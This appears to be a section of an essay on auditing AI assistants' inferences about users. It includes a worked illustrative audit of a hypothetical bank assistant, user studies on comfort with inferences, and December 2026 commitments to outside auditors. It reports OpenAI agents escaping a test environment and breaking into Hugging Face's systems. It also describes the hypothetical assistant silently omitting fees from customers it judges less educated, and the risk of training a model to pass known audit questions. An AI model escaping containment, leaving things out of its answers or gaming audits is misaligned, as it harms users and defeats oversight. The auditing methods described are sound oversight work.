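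An auditor with access to a model's internals could in principle show that the model has not made an inference. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adapting its answers to the user's politics. But a classifier could detect the words "as a conservative", so I expect a model would fail this test even if the user's politics had no effect on its answers. The test seems more useful for politics that the user never mentioned.

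Companies resist giving auditors access because they want to protect trade secrets and private information. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditor's tests without letting anyone copy the model, or a secure room on the company's premises, similar to international inspections of nuclear sites. Goyal and colleagues describe how limited such a visit can be. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An auditor investigating a complaint about pension advice probably can't expect more access than these researchers had.

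### A worked audit

Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant called Tally. A consumer group suspects that Tally gives simpler financial answers to people it takes to be less educated, and the bank agrees to give an auditor access to the model's activations. Tally, the bank and all the figures given for them below are illustrative.

A simpler answer about pensions isn't necessarily worse, and many people with doctorates would like one. The auditor therefore writes down a standard before testing. Tally may use plainer words, but it must not leave out a cost, a risk or a cheaper alternative because of an estimate of the customer's education. Two financial advisers list what a complete answer to each test question must contain, and later grade the answers without seeing which version of the question produced them.

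Each question has one version with correct spelling and one with three spelling mistakes. In a second set of pairs, the spelling stays the same and the customer's job changes from lab technician to warehouse worker. Neither cue is perfect, since Tally might misread a misspelled question, and a job is evidence of income as well as education.

The auditor expects Tally to leave something out of 10% of its answers to correctly spelled questions, and wants to be able to detect a rise to 15%. The usual formula for the number of conversations in each group is

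n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, the result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = 682. A slightly more careful formula gives 686, so the auditor plans for about 690 conversations per group. With only 100 per group, the power would be about 19%, so the auditor would probably miss the problem. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5% would take about 2,500 per group.

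The 690 questions should all be different, because 690 rewordings of the same ten would be much weaker evidence. Using each question in both versions makes the formula slightly conservative, because differences between the questions largely cancel out.

For the internal reading, the auditor trains a probe to predict the level of education that Tally assumes in its answers to follow-up requests. The probe is right 81% of the time, compared with a text-only floor of 70%. With a ceiling of 100%, it recovers (0.81 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 37% of the headroom. The auditor then intervenes to change Tally's estimate and uses a second, independent probe to check that the estimate changed.

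| Test (all figures illustrative) | Answers with something missing | Reading for "no degree" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling | 69 of 690 (10.0%) | 0.40 |
| Spelling mistakes | 110 of 690 (15.9%) | 0.62 |
| Spelling mistakes, estimate moved back | 80 of 690 (11.6%) | 0.40 |
| Spelling mistakes, random change of the same size | 106 of 690 (15.4%) | 0.61 |
| Lab technician | 71 of 690 (10.3%) | 0.38 |
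| Warehouse worker | 76 of 690 (11.0%) | 0.45 |

The spelling mistakes led to 41 more incomplete answers. Moving the estimate back removed 30 of them, and the random change removed 4. The 11 that remained after moving the estimate back might come from misread questions or from chance.

To test whether spelling supports the estimate, the auditor surveys 1,000 consenting customers. Of these, 40% have no degree. Three or more spelling mistakes appear in 18% of their messages and 12% of the graduates' messages, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A message with that many mistakes should therefore raise the odds of "no degree" from 0.40/0.60 to 1, a probability of 50%. Tally's reading of 0.62, if treated as a probability, would require a ratio of about 2.4. Tally's estimates also aren't reliable. They are right for 61% of the surveyed customers, and answering "degree" every time would be right for 60%.

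Even a perfectly accurate estimate of a customer's education would not justify leaving out a fee, because people without degrees have to pay it too. Tally lists every cost 94% of the time when the auditor asks it to, but an ordinary customer has no way of knowing they need to ask.

The auditor's finding might read like this:

> All figures are illustrative. Tally 3.1 left out a required cost, risk or alternative in 15.9% of its answers to questions with spelling mistakes and 10.0% of its answers to the same questions without them, a difference of 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.5). Resetting Tally's internal estimate of the customer's education to its value without the mistakes removed most of this difference, but a random change did not. Tally probably infers that customers who misspell words are less educated and gives them less complete answers for that reason.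 Spelling mistakes do not justify so large a change in the estimate, and no estimate of education would justify the omissions. We found no clear effect of occupation, but we could have missed a rise in omissions of up to 4 percentage points. Changing the education estimate also changed Tally's estimate of income, which may explain part of the result. We tested only one version of Tally, in English, on questions about loans and pensions. We do not know how many real customers received incomplete answers.

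The finding gives both rates as well as the difference, because the bank could close the gap by leaving out fees for everyone.

### What people accept and what they can foresee

Tally's customers might not object to any of this, because someone who never sees the missing fee may be happy with a short, friendly answer.

The best evidence on how people react to inferences about themselves comes from a study by Monteiro and colleagues, in which 18 ChatGPT users reviewed inferences drawn from their own chats. The study's software, the Reflective Layer, linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants rated up to 12 inferences each, for a total of 215 ratings. They chose half of the inferences themselves, and the other half were those the software scored as most sensitive. Their average scores were 4.0 out of 5 for comfort, 4.33 for feeling interested and 1.67 for feeling upset.

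Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences misrepresented them. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. It also treated another participant's single request as a lasting habit. Other inferences were accurate but out of place. For example, one participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising.

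Participants' comfort also depended on who would use an inference. Average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it and 2.34 if outside tools acted on it. The participants were frequent users who knew a lot about AI and were willing to run their chat histories through a research tool, so other people may be less comfortable.

People often don't know what they are accepting, which makes acceptance a less useful standard. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025) gave 240 American adults four short texts each and asked which of eight attributes, such as age or occupation, a language model could infer from each text. Participants identified the right attribute 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% got all four texts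 right.

The participants then learned the answer and tried to rewrite the text to prevent the inference. They succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with a simple prompt. In one text, a taxi driver described turning 30 and wrote that people then "respected me driving them around more". A participant changed this to people taking the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides", which left the clue in place. The texts were synthetic online comments, so people might do better with their own messages. But the participants knew the study was about privacy and were looking for clues, which few people do while asking for a recipe.

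I think users' acceptance of an inference is separate from its reasonableness, though it is useful evidence for two of the audit questions. Users are good judges of whether an inference fits the purpose for which they shared something, and a challenge procedure they can't use has failed. But their comfort doesn't show that the evidence supports an inference. In the Reflective Layer study, comfort rose with how useful people found an inference (a rank correlation of 0.61), and a useful conclusion can still be a lucky guess. People may also reject a well-supported inference. One participant felt violated by an accurate inference about legal records connected with gender identity, which is a good reason to restrict the inference but doesn't make the reasoning unsound.

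### Auditing without creating new harms

To find out whether an assistant misjudges people with chronic illnesses, an auditor has to know which users are chronically ill. Wang and colleagues used synthetic texts partly because collecting real conversations along with people's true attributes would raise serious privacy concerns. Monteiro and colleagues kept the inferences inside the study software and collected only those that participants chose to share. An auditor could similarly let the company that runs the assistant match survey answers to conversations and report only totals, but would then have to trust the company's matching.

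Recording the inferences also creates a privacy risk. If a probe checks every message for signs of illness and the results are saved, an estimate that would have been discarded after the model answered becomes a health record, which people may have a legal right to see and which thieves can steal. Using test conversations where possible and keeping only counts from real ones is safer, but the next auditor then can't re-examine the individual readings.

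The assistant may also change before anyone reads the report. The finding about Tally 3.1 is not evidence that Tally 3.2 has the same fault, since further training can change which information a model uses. The bank could rerun the 690 pairs on each new version fairly easily, but the auditor would have to check the probe again and perhaps retrain it, because the same activations may no longer mean the same thing.

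If the bank knows the questions, it can train Tally to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw, a risk that Casper and colleagues warn about for black-box tests. The auditor should therefore publish the method and some examples, keep most of the questions secret and write new ones for each audit. The auditor should also check Tally's activations. If they show that spelling mistakes still raise the estimate of "no degree" but the answers no longer change, the bank may have stopped Tally from acting on the estimate, or it may have fixed only those questions. The auditor can find out which by testing Tally on new questions.

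### Will the new auditors look at this?

Six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed in December 2026 to each hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, as part of an accord they had signed at the White House in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to *Self-policing, internal checks* (Hindustan Times, 2026), companies set their own safety controls under the accord, and internal and outside reviewers then check them.

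The White House says the auditors will "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The only specific aim the article quotes for the companies' controls is that models should not get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments don't mention inferences about users. An auditor could interpret "model safety" to include how an assistant responds to a child or to someone in distress, but the quoted wording doesn't require it. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Unless a company includes user inferences in its auditor's contract, the auditor will probably not examine them.
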